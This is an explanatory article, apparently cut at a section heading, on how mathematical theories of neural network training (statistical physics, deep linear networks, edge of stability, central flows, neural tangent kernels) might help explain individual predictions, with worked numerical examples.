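# Mathematical theory of trained neural networks as a route to interpretability

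## Weights, averages and four questions about a single prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit a collection of examples, so no programmer chooses them. Often the trained network works very well, but no one can say why it gives a particular answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain these answers. Many of its researchers take trained networks apart and experiment on the pieces. Several groups of physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists start instead from mathematical theory about how the weights behave together.

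### A network small enough to work out by hand

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on the input x. The following network takes in one number and gives out one number:

f(x; w) = a₁ · max(0, u₁x) + a₂ · max(0, u₂x)

The network has two neurons. Each multiplies the input by its own weight u, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these two values, weighted by a₁ and a₂. The two neurons form a hidden layer, whose width is the number of neurons in it, here 2. Deep networks stack many such layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its input.

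Training begins from random weights. Suppose these are u₁ = 1, u₂ = −1, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, and the training data consist of a single example, in which the input 2 should give 3. At the start the network gives 1 · 2 + 0.5 · 0 = 2. The loss measures the error, and with squared error it is (2 − 3)² = 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes how fast the loss changes with each weight (the gradient) and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the gradient is −4 for both u₁ and a₁. It is 0 for u₂ and a₂, because the second neuron outputs 0 when the input is positive. The size of the step is set by the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.05, u₁ and a₁ both rise to 1.2 and the output rises to 2.88. A few more steps bring it very close to 3.

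Real training differs mainly in scale. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (Carleo, Cirac and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method, in which the loss is an average over all the training examples and each step uses only a small batch of them. The order of the data and the starting weights are random, and they make up most of what practitioners mean by the seed of a training run. Since the goal is to predict well on new inputs, practitioners also keep back a test set to estimate the error on them.

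When the trained network is given the input −1, the first neuron outputs 0, the second outputs 1, and the network outputs 0.5. If the random draw had given a₂ = −0.5, training would have gone exactly the same way and the network would have fitted its example just as well, but its output on −1 would be −0.5. The data give no reason to prefer either answer. This case is extreme, since no real data set has only one example, but it shows the simplest way a seed can affect a prediction.

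### Complexity, not secrecy

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can inspect everything inside it, even though such networks are often called black boxes. Roberts and Yaida, in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, point out that researchers have a complete microscopic description of how a trained network computes, which is the instructions for passing an input through its layers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add that experimenters can also record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. The obstacle, they write, is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Companies keep the weights of many commercial models private, but their own researchers, who have those weights, face the same difficulty.

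Some of that complexity already appears in the two-neuron network. The gradient for a₁ depends on the current value of u₁, and vice versa, so the weights do not move independently. A neuron can also drop out of the sum when the input changes sign. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens, which are word-sized pieces of text. Roberts and Yaida stress that the final weights depend jointly and nonlinearly on the random starting weights, the details of the learning algorithm and the particular training examples. A printout of every multiplication that leads to a single output would be a complete account of that output, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

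### What it means to study weights collectively

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and physicists don't try to track them individually. The gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of the gas whatever each molecule is doing. Simon and colleagues point out that physicists derive this law for an infinite number of particles, and that it then holds closely for a finite quantity of real gas. Theorists of neural networks hope to do the same. They replace the weights with a few summary quantities, let the network grow without limit so that the sums become tractable, and then work out how far a finite network departs from the result.

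This strategy rests on the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. Showing that finite size brings a general benefit obtainable in no other way would refute it.

The counterpart of pressure is an aggregate statistic, one number that summarises many weights, inputs or training runs. The most familiar is the average test loss. Another is sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. Simon and colleagues say that the quantities that follow laws are typically aggregate statistics, but they warn that most aggregate statistics follow no simple law, or none that anyone has found.

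The gas law predicts pressure but not where a given molecule will go next, and it isn't obvious which of the two a single prediction resembles more. The output on one input sums contributions from many neurons, much as pressure sums many collisions, which gives some reason to hope that it behaves like pressure. But the signs and sizes of those contributions depend partly on a random draw, and the output of 0.5 or −0.5 above shows that the effects of that draw need not average out.

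### Four decades of borrowing from physics

This line of work began in 1982, when John Hopfield published a network that stores patterns and restores them from fragments. His model let physicists apply the mathematics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used that mathematics to calculate how much such a network can store. They kept the connection weights fixed and let the neurons fluctuate. In papers of 1987 and 1988, Elizabeth Gardner instead let the weights fluctuate and asked what share of all possible weight settings gets every training example right. That share can only shrink as examples are added. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) describes learning in this approach as "statistical mechanics in the space of interactions".

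Gardner's method gave learning curves, which show a network's typical error as a function of the number of examples. It also led to an unexpected result in 1990, when Géza Györgyi showed that a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, can jump abruptly from bad to good generalisation as the number of examples increases (*Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences*, 2022).

Carleo and colleagues place the peak of this research in the early 1990s and concede that it had little influence on machine learning at the time. Machine learning theorists wanted guarantees that hold for any data. But in 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers found that standard image classifiers can fit completely random labels perfectly. A guarantee that also covers random labels is too weak to be useful, yet the same networks generalise well when they train on the true labels. Such puzzles renewed interest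 in the physicists' question of what happens typically rather than in the worst case. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) credits them with using tools from physics to lay the foundations of machine learning.

The mathematics now covers networks that earlier solvable models left out. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) sorts those earlier models by their simplifications. Some have only a handful of neurons, some keep their inner weights frozen at random values, and others drop the nonlinearity or have far more weights than data. The paper's own calculation covers nonlinear networks with several layers, a width proportional to the input size, and about as many examples as weights. It assumes that the training data come from another random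 network of the same shape. It also describes the best possible learner and makes no claim about how training reaches it. The dynamics of training have meanwhile become a subject in their own right. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the frontier as shifting from static descriptions towards how internal features change as a network learns.

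### Two averages that are easy to confuse

Much of this theory uses averages, so it matters what each average is taken over. The example can be reduced to a single neuron, f(x) = a · max(0, x), where a coin flip sets a to +1 or −1 and the inputs 2 and −2 are equally common.

| | Network with a = +1 | Network with a = −1 | Average over networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output on 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
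| Output on −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the two inputs | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The average over networks, in the last column, is zero for every input. The fixed-network average, in the bottom row, is the average over inputs for one network, and it is always 1 or −1. A theory that predicts the last column therefore gives a correct number that does not describe any individual network. Such a theory can do somewhat better by squaring each fixed-network average before averaging over networks. The result is 1, which gives the typical size of the fixed-network average but not its sign.

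Physicists call the average over networks "annealed" and the average for a fixed network "quenched". Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* because their method uses the weights of one particular network, whereas other work in deep learning theory often averages over the choice of weights.

Even for a fixed network, the average output can differ from every prediction the network makes. The network with a = +1 outputs either 2 or 0, but its average output is 1.

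### Four questions about one output

Someone with one trained network, one input and a puzzling output may want to know any of four things. One is what the output will be. Anyone who has the weights can find this by running the network once, so a theory adds something only if it can predict the output without the run, for instance before training. Another is stability, which is whether a network retrained on the same data with a different seed would give the same output. The two-neuron network is stable on the input 2, at least for the two draws of a₂ considered above, and unstable on −1.

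The third question is about the output's source in the training data, meaning the examples whose removal or alteration would have changed it. The output of 3 comes from the one training example, while the output of 0.5 is left over from the starting weights and doesn't depend on any example. The fourth question is about the mechanism, the steps by which the network gets from input to output. In the little network, the first neuron responds to positive inputs, and by the end of training its two weights together multiply them by 1.5. For a large network, the full list of steps is useless, so the question becomes whether a much shorter description accounts for the same output.

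Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the two-neuron network starts from u₁ = u₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, gradient descent on the same example again brings its output for input 2 to 3, with each neuron now contributing half. The value and the source are the same as before, but the mechanism is different.

A related distinction arises in law. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant may want the reasons for that refusal, while a regulator may want to know how the software treats applicants in general. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi separate explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of "specific decisions", and doubt that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have automated decisions explained. In *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions,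 Legally*, Mostowy (2020) reports that scholars still disagree about whether the regulation entitles a person to "an individualized explanation of a single decision".

The four questions are about individual decisions, while most mathematical theory of networks explains whole systems. A law could predict the test loss of the bank's model to several decimal places and still have no bearing on a particular refusal. But a theory of the system can sometimes answer a question about individual decisions. If it showed that training from any random seed gives the same decision on every application of a certain kind, it would also show that each of those decisions is stable.

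### The schools, and mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability addresses the fourth question directly. Its practitioners reverse engineer a trained network by looking for features, the quantities the network encodes in the activity of its neurons, and circuits, the structured steps by which successive layers combine those features into a computation. Simon and colleagues credit the approach with many striking discoveries in large models, but regard it as still largely qualitative and note that its practitioners share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. One candidate comes from theorists at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. They conjecture that whatever one can estimate by running a network on random samples, one should be able to estimate at least as well from its structure. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*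 suggests that this principle could define the field.

The mathematical schools study networks more abstractly. Theories of training, which Simon and colleagues propose calling learning mechanics, use simplified models and empirical laws to predict aggregate statistics. The theory of infinitely wide networks calculates how outputs are distributed over random initial weights, often using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Singular learning theory studies the geometry of the loss around trained weights. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes its aim as relating the training data to structures inside the model. Another group studies the statistics of trained weight matrices, the tables of weights between layers, and finds patterns that correlate with how well a network performs. The Alignment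 Research Center calculates the average output of a particular network from its weights alone, but its methods so far rely on the weights being random rather than trained (*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*). Sceptics argue that all such theory is too coarse or studies the wrong object.

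## Theories of training that predict averages

In a paper published in April 2026 and revised in November, Simon and colleagues propose a learning mechanics, by analogy with the branch of physics that works out how forces move objects. In training, the gradient of the loss acts much like a force that moves the whole set of weights. They want a theory that starts from the actual rules of training and makes numerical predictions that simple experiments can check. It should cover the course of training, the internal features and the final weights together, and spare engineers much of the trial and error in choosing settings such as the learning rate. It should also be "humble", meaning reliable in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot describe. They expect the theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise unusual networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple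 account of the networks that matter in practice.

Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Theorists have found simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly. Calculations get easier when the width or depth of a network goes to infinity. Some large-scale quantities follow simple empirical laws, such as the power laws that relate a model's test loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Researchers have begun to separate the effects of different training settings. For example, if the learning rate and the number of examples per step are both doubled and the number of steps is halved, the weights often follow nearly the same path. Finally, very different networks often behave alike. They cite image generators of different designs that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. This agreement extends to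 individual outputs, whereas most of the other evidence concerns aggregate statistics.

Some critics object that only a model's high-level behaviour matters and that a theory of weights is too low-level to capture it. Simon and colleagues reply that networks need study at several levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals its psychology. They concede that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning. It can, however, test assumptions made in mechanistic interpretability, such as that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and explain how mechanisms form during training. Under this division, explaining a single prediction would fall mostly to interpretability.

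### A learning curve from first principles

The method is easiest to see in a deep linear network, which lacks the step that sets negative values to zero. With one hidden layer, its output is y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of weights into and out of the hidden layer. A single matrix could compute anything this network can. Its training is still nonlinear because the two sets of weights multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these training dynamics exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

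Suppose that each input names a living thing and each output lists its properties. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength, s. The strongest might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, that the learning rate is small enough for the steps to merge into a continuous motion, and that each pattern starts with its own direction in the hidden layer. The patterns then develop independently, and two numbers describe each of them: a, the strength of its weights into the hidden layer, and b, the strength of its weights out of it. The network's current version of the pattern has strength ab, and gradient descent on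 the error ½(s − ab)² gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Now let u = ab. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start out equal they stay equal, so that a² + b² = 2u, and therefore

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Progress is slow at first because u is small, and slow again at the end because s − u is small. In between it is fast, so the learning curve is S-shaped. Integrating the equation gives the time that u takes to grow from a starting value u₀ to half its final strength:

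t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned after (τ/6) ln 2999, or about 1.33τ, and a pattern of strength 1 after (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its final strength. The network therefore learns in stages, with long plateaus between sudden improvements, even though the data and the training procedure stay the same.

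Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with simulations on 32 artificial items, whose thousand features came from a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights, even though such weights don't satisfy the assumption about separate directions. It also came close for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem. The order of learning seems to hold more widely, as Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. The textbook chapter *Neural networks* (2023) describes later work in which deep linear networks qualitatively reproduced how children come to divide broad categories into finer ones.

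For this model, the theory predicts much more than averages. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the fully trained weights always multiply to the same matrix whatever their starting values, so one can calculate the output on any input before training. If the hidden layer has only ten neurons, the network learns only the ten strongest patterns, so one can predict that it will make errors on items whose properties depend on the missing patterns. These results depend on the model being linear in its inputs. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem finding a comparably general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs.

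### What stays constant during training

The equations for a and b also imply that a² − b² never changes, since a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in which multiplying a and dividing b by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. In physics, Noether's theorem links continuous symmetries like this one to conserved quantities. For example, energy is conserved when the laws of physics don't change over time.

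The same holds for whole matrices. Write E for the gap between the correlations in the data and the network's current version of them. Gradient descent with very small steps follows

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀE

τ dW₂/dt = EW₁ᵀ

where the superscript T means that rows and columns change places. Multiplying the first equation by W₁ᵀ on the right and the second by W₂ᵀ on the left gives the same matrix, W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ, on both right-hand sides. So (dW₁/dt)W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀ(dW₂/dt). Adding to each side its own transpose turns this into

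d/dt (W₁W₁ᵀ) = d/dt (W₂ᵀW₂),

and W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays at its starting value throughout training. In a deeper linear network the law holds for every pair of neighbouring layers.

This law has counterparts in nonlinear networks. Doubling the input weight, p, of a neuron that sets negative values to zero and halving its output weight, q, leaves its output unchanged, so p² − q² stays constant during training. Suppose both neurons in the earlier two-neuron network start with p = 1 and q = 0.5, and the input 2 should give 3. Infinitely many weights fit this example, since it only requires pq = 0.75 in each neuron. But p² − q² must stay at its starting value of 0.75, and only p ≈ 1.10 and q ≈ 0.68 meet both conditions, so one can find the final weights without simulating training.

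Steps of finite size break the law slightly. One step with a learning rate of 0.05 takes p to 1.1 and q to 0.7, and the difference between their squares falls from 0.75 to 0.72. This error is predictable, because it equals the squared learning rate times the difference between the two squared gradients. Simon and colleagues note that similar laws hold for several components of modern networks, and that ordinary training breaks them weakly and predictably. Such a law is more informative about mechanism than about outputs, because it fixes the balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, while the output depends only on their product.

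### Replacing the weights with a few overlaps

Nonlinear networks become tractable if the theorist also chooses how the data are generated. In a teacher–student model, a teacher network with fixed weights supplies the correct answers, and a student network trains on them. Each input is a list of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance 1.

In the simplest case both networks are single linear neurons, the teacher with weights v and the student with weights w. The student's average squared error is then

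Q − 2R + T, where Q = w·w, R = w·v and T = v·v.

Q and T are the squared lengths of the two weight vectors, and R is their overlap, which measures how closely they point the same way. With a thousand inputs, the student has a thousand weights, but its average error depends only on Q and R, since T never changes. The same reduction works for nonlinear neurons. Each neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, and for bell-curve inputs the overlaps determine the joint distribution of all these sums. If the student and teacher have two neurons each, seven changing numbers replace the student's 2,000 weights: four overlaps between student and teacher neurons and three among the student's own. Each new example shifts the overlaps slightly at random, but with very many inputs these shifts average out, and the overlaps follow ordinary differential equations that a computer can solve quickly.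 The earliest work of this kind that Simon and colleagues cite is by David Saad and Sara Solla, from 1995.

Overlaps can show differences in training that can't be seen from the loss. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a student with 200 neurons learns from a teacher with three. When the student's output is multiplied by a small constant, its neurons gather around the teacher's three directions. The loss also falls with a large constant, but the neurons barely move.

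But the overlaps also discard information. If the teacher's weights are (1, 0, 0), students with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) both have Q = 1 and R = 0.8. Their average squared error is therefore the same, 0.4, and they are the same student in the theory. But on the input (0, 1, 0), the first outputs 0.6 and the second −0.6, while the teacher outputs 0.

### Training at the edge of stability

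The solutions for linear networks assume very small steps. Engineers take larger steps to save time, which can make training unstable. For example, the loss L = ½Sx² depends on one weight, x, and has curvature S everywhere. Its gradient is Sx, so a step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηS)x. When S is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks towards the minimum at 0. When S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

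*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a learning rate η of 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8, and gradient descent converges. With η at 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and an error of 1 grows to about 38 in twenty steps. Textbook analyses therefore assume that the sharpness, which is the largest curvature (20 in this bowl), stays below 2/η.

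Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tracked the sharpness while training networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, using all the training examples at every step. In one run the learning rate was 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness climbed until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, by more each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. But the run did not diverge. The loss kept falling in the long term, with many brief rises, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. In another run they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had levelled off. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

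The climb, which they call progressive sharpening, can be large. When they trained a VGG, a common type of image network, with nearly infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. To keep it below the threshold throughout, the learning rate would have to be under 0.0009, which they consider unreasonably small. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of the climb that works for realistic networks. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the climb happens only if the sharpness starts below the level at which it will settle and the learning rate is small enough to let it rise.

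Researchers understand better why the climb stops at 2/η. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, mentions a very small example, with two weights and the loss L = ½yx² − εy, where ε is a small positive number. The loss has the shape of a valley. Its floor lies along x = 0, and y is both the position along the floor and the sharpness there. One step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

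x → (1 − ηy)x

y → y + η(ε − ½x²)

As long as x is small, y rises. Once y passes 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2ε, the bracket in the second line turns negative and y falls. Eventually y drops back below 2/η, the swings in x shrink, and the cycle starts again. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the sharpness cycles around 6.67, and y switches between rising and falling when x is about 0.14 on either side of the floor. Berthier's main example has two further terms, one of which makes the cycle die down gradually, as it does in real training.

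Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee had found the same feedback for a general loss in 2022. Suppose the weights sit at a distance x from their average position w̄ along the steepest direction, e. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSe + ½x²∇S,

where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. The middle term changes sign with x, so it produces the swings and cancels over time. The last term doesn't cancel, since x² is positive on both sides, and every step against it lowers the sharpness. The usual analysis stops at the middle term and so misses the brake.

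### Following the average path

The swings are hard to predict in detail, especially when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average them out. Their central flow replaces x² with its local average over time, σ²:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Below the threshold, σ² is zero. At the threshold, the theory uses the only value of σ² that holds the sharpness exactly at 2/η. In Berthier's valley, this value is 2ε, which matches the balance point above. The flow also accounts for the loss observed during training. The weights are mostly on the valley walls, where the loss is higher than on the floor by an average of ½Sσ². Since S = 2/η, this equals σ²/η.

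Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the flow on six architectures, including an image network, a transformer and a newer sequence model called Mamba. When real training and the flow started from the same weights, they generally stayed close in weight space, whereas the path for infinitesimal steps drifted away. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings.

These results are strong for a theory of real networks, but they have limits. The predictions are less accurate at large learning rates and in networks with abrupt nonlinearities such as max(0, x), and they are often less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, than for squared error. The networks were small because the calculation takes a lot of compute, and every training step used the whole data set. The derivation was informal. Berthier recovers the flow in the limit of ever steeper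 valley walls, but presents this as a well-supported conjecture, not a theorem. How much to average out is partly a matter of choice. *Rod Flow* (2026) presents a rival equation that keeps the size of the swings as a variable. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) attributes the differences between the two to the central flow averaging over the slow rise and fall of the sharpness as well as the fast swings.

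When training uses small batches, as it usually does, the sharpness of the full loss need not settle at 2/η. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), a related measure of curvature, computed batch by batch, does settle there.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 saved states from more than 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each state they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for directions that curve downwards, and simulated further training at various learning rates. At many of the states, the simulation diverged at learning rates close to the one actually in use, a sign that training was at the edge of stability. This did not happen when batches were small or once the learning rate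 had dropped far enough. Since engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, a finished language model may no longer be at the edge.

### What the averages omit about one input

The central flow averages over time within a single run and starts from that run's own weights, so it describes a particular network. During training at the edge of stability, the network's output on any one example fluctuates, and the flow traces a smooth curve through the fluctuations. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that this curve generally matches the real network's predictions, but that the match breaks down more easily than the match in the loss. When they raised the learning rate for one image network, its output on an arbitrary test image visibly departed from the flow, while the loss curves still agreed.

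*Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) averages over runs instead. Its equations follow the mean and spread of the weights across many networks trained on different random batches. In tests on a linear network and a small classifier of handwritten digits, the equations predicted the mean better than the theory for infinitesimal steps did. The equations fail when the distribution of the weights is far from a bell curve, as it would be if the runs split between two solutions. The mean would then describe no individual network, as in the earlier coin-flip example.

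Sharpness has a different limitation, because it is a single number for the whole training set. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, asked which examples benefit from training at the edge. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks, and when the sharpness reached 2/η they split the run in two. One copy continued at the edge, and the other had its learning rate halved, which took it off the edge until its sharpness reached the new threshold. They compared four groups of 50 training examples: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, artificially distorted images and images with wrong labels. The copy at the edge learned the distorted and mislabelled images faster than the other copy did, and the typical and borderline ones more slowly.

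This happens because a group gains if its gradient keeps pointing along the steepest direction and doesn't fade. When Kwag and colleagues distorted the images by the same amount but in random directions, the advantage largely vanished. They saw the same kind of trade-off with other architectures and data, though it weakened as the number of classes grew. The same sharpness can thus help one image and hurt another in the same training set, and predicting which will gain requires their individual gradients.

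Simon and colleagues do not count such omissions as a defect. They write that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world, and they want a theory that "sacrifices detail in favor of insight". That is a good answer for an engineer who has to choose a learning rate, but it is less help to someone with a question about a particular photograph. They do point out that partial theories can be useful well before anyone has a theory of a whole model. In one of their examples, methods based on the neural tangent kernel already help to trace a network's individual outputs back to its training data.

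## Infinitely wide networks, where outputs can be calculated

Letting the width go to infinity also simplifies the mathematics, and in the best-studied version it gives a formula for the network's output on any single input. A theory that reduces a thousand weights to two overlaps cannot do this, because networks with the same overlaps can give different outputs on a particular input.

Engineers compute how heat spreads through a metal bar by dividing the bar into short segments and time into short steps. A finer grid gives an answer closer to that for a continuous bar. According to the Discretization Hypothesis, a real neural network approximates an infinite one in the same way. Simon and colleagues compare width and depth to space and time, and suggest that the learning rate, batch size and amount of data may work similarly. On this view, a larger network performs better because its discretisation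 error is smaller, and a small network's only advantage is that it saves resources. One experiment with very wide networks seems at first to refute the hypothesis by showing a benefit that only finite size provides.

### Random networks with many neurons

Take a network like the earlier two-neuron one, but with n neurons:

f(x) = c · [a₁ max(0, u₁x) + … + aₙ max(0, uₙx)]

Each a and each u is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and c is a constant still to be chosen. On the input 2, a neuron contributes 2 with probability 1/4, −2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum in brackets has variance 2n and a typical size of √(2n), which grows with the width and is about 141 for 10,000 neurons. Setting c = n^(−1/2) keeps the typical output at about 1.4 at any width. Engineers usually get the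 same effect by giving the starting weights a typical size of n^(−1/2) in every layer after the first, because each neuron there also sums n terms.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random terms, scaled in this way, follows a bell curve. The starting output on the input 2 is therefore close to a draw from a bell curve with variance 2, even though each neuron contributes one of only three values. The theorem also covers several inputs at once, so at infinite width the starting outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, it is completely described by its covariance, which measures how the outputs on two inputs vary together. In this network, the covariance for inputs x and x′ is xx′/2 if they have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The outputs on 1 and 2 therefore rise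 and fall together, while the output on −1 is independent of both.

Radford Neal derived this result for networks with one hidden layer in 1994. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep networks by working through the layers in turn. If K is the covariance in one layer, the covariance in the next is

K′(x, x′) = B + W · E[φ(z)φ(z′)]

where φ is the nonlinearity, z and z′ are drawn from a joint bell curve with covariance K, E denotes the average over those draws, and B and W are constants set by the size of the starting weights. A computer can repeat this step for as many layers as the network has, without drawing a single random weight.

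In the same paper, Lee and colleagues used the covariance to make predictions. If we draw many random networks and keep only those that fit the training data, their outputs on a new input follow a bell curve whose mean and variance have exact formulas. Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with those of normally trained networks on handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. As the trained networks became wider, their accuracy approached that of the formulas. The predicted variance for each input was strongly correlated with the trained networks' errors.

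### A formula for the trained output

Selecting random networks isn't the same as training one. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what gradient descent does at infinite width. Their result is easiest to derive by assuming that the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀. The output is then nearly linear in them:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

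Here ∇f(x; w₀) lists how fast the output on x changes with each weight. Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors over training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and let the steps be very small. Gradient descent then moves the weights according to

dw/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

and the output on any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, changes according to

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

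The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is large when the network's outputs on two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

In a finite network, Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both complications disappear as the width grows. The kernel settles on a fixed function, determined by the architecture and the scale of the starting weights, and stays there throughout training. This makes the equation solvable. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each training input, and y the list of targets. The training errors shrink as e^(−Kt), and adding up their effect on the output over the whole of training gives

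f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

for a network whose output starts at zero and which trains until it fits the data exactly.

Suppose there are two training examples, K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and the targets are 1 and −1. The two numbers that K turns into these targets are 2 and −2, since 1 · 2 + 0.5 · (−2) = 1 and 0.5 · 2 + 1 · (−2) = −1. If a new input has kernel values 0.8 and 0.3 with the two examples, the trained network's output on it is 0.8 · 2 + 0.3 · (−2) = 1.0. This is a prediction for one network and one input, and anyone can calculate it before training begins. The sum splits into 1.6 from the first example and −0.6 from the second, which is why kernels are useful for tracing outputs to training data.

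The solution also describes the network during training. In this example, the output at time t is 1 − e^(−t/2), which reaches 0.63 at t = 2. If both targets were 1, the errors would shrink three times as fast, because K has eigenvalue 1.5 for targets that agree and 0.5 for targets that are opposite. In general, the network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first.

A real network's output doesn't start at zero. If f₀ is the random starting output, and f₀(X) lists its values on the training inputs, the full formula is

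f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X)]

The part in square brackets varies with the seed. In the coin-flip network, Θ(x, x′) is xx′ for inputs of the same sign and 0 otherwise. So after training on the single example that 2 should give 3, every seed gives 1.5 on the input 1. The output on −1 keeps its random starting value, which has variance 1/2. The two-neuron network also had a stable and an unstable output, but here we can calculate the size of the instability in advance from the formula.

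Jacot and colleagues tested the formula on a small problem with four training points on a circle. They trained networks of widths 50 and 1,000, using ten random starts for each width. Even at width 50, the mean and spread of the trained outputs were close to the theoretical values. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the method to classifiers, whose trained outputs solve an equation that balances the classification loss against a pull towards the starting outputs.

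### Why the features stay still

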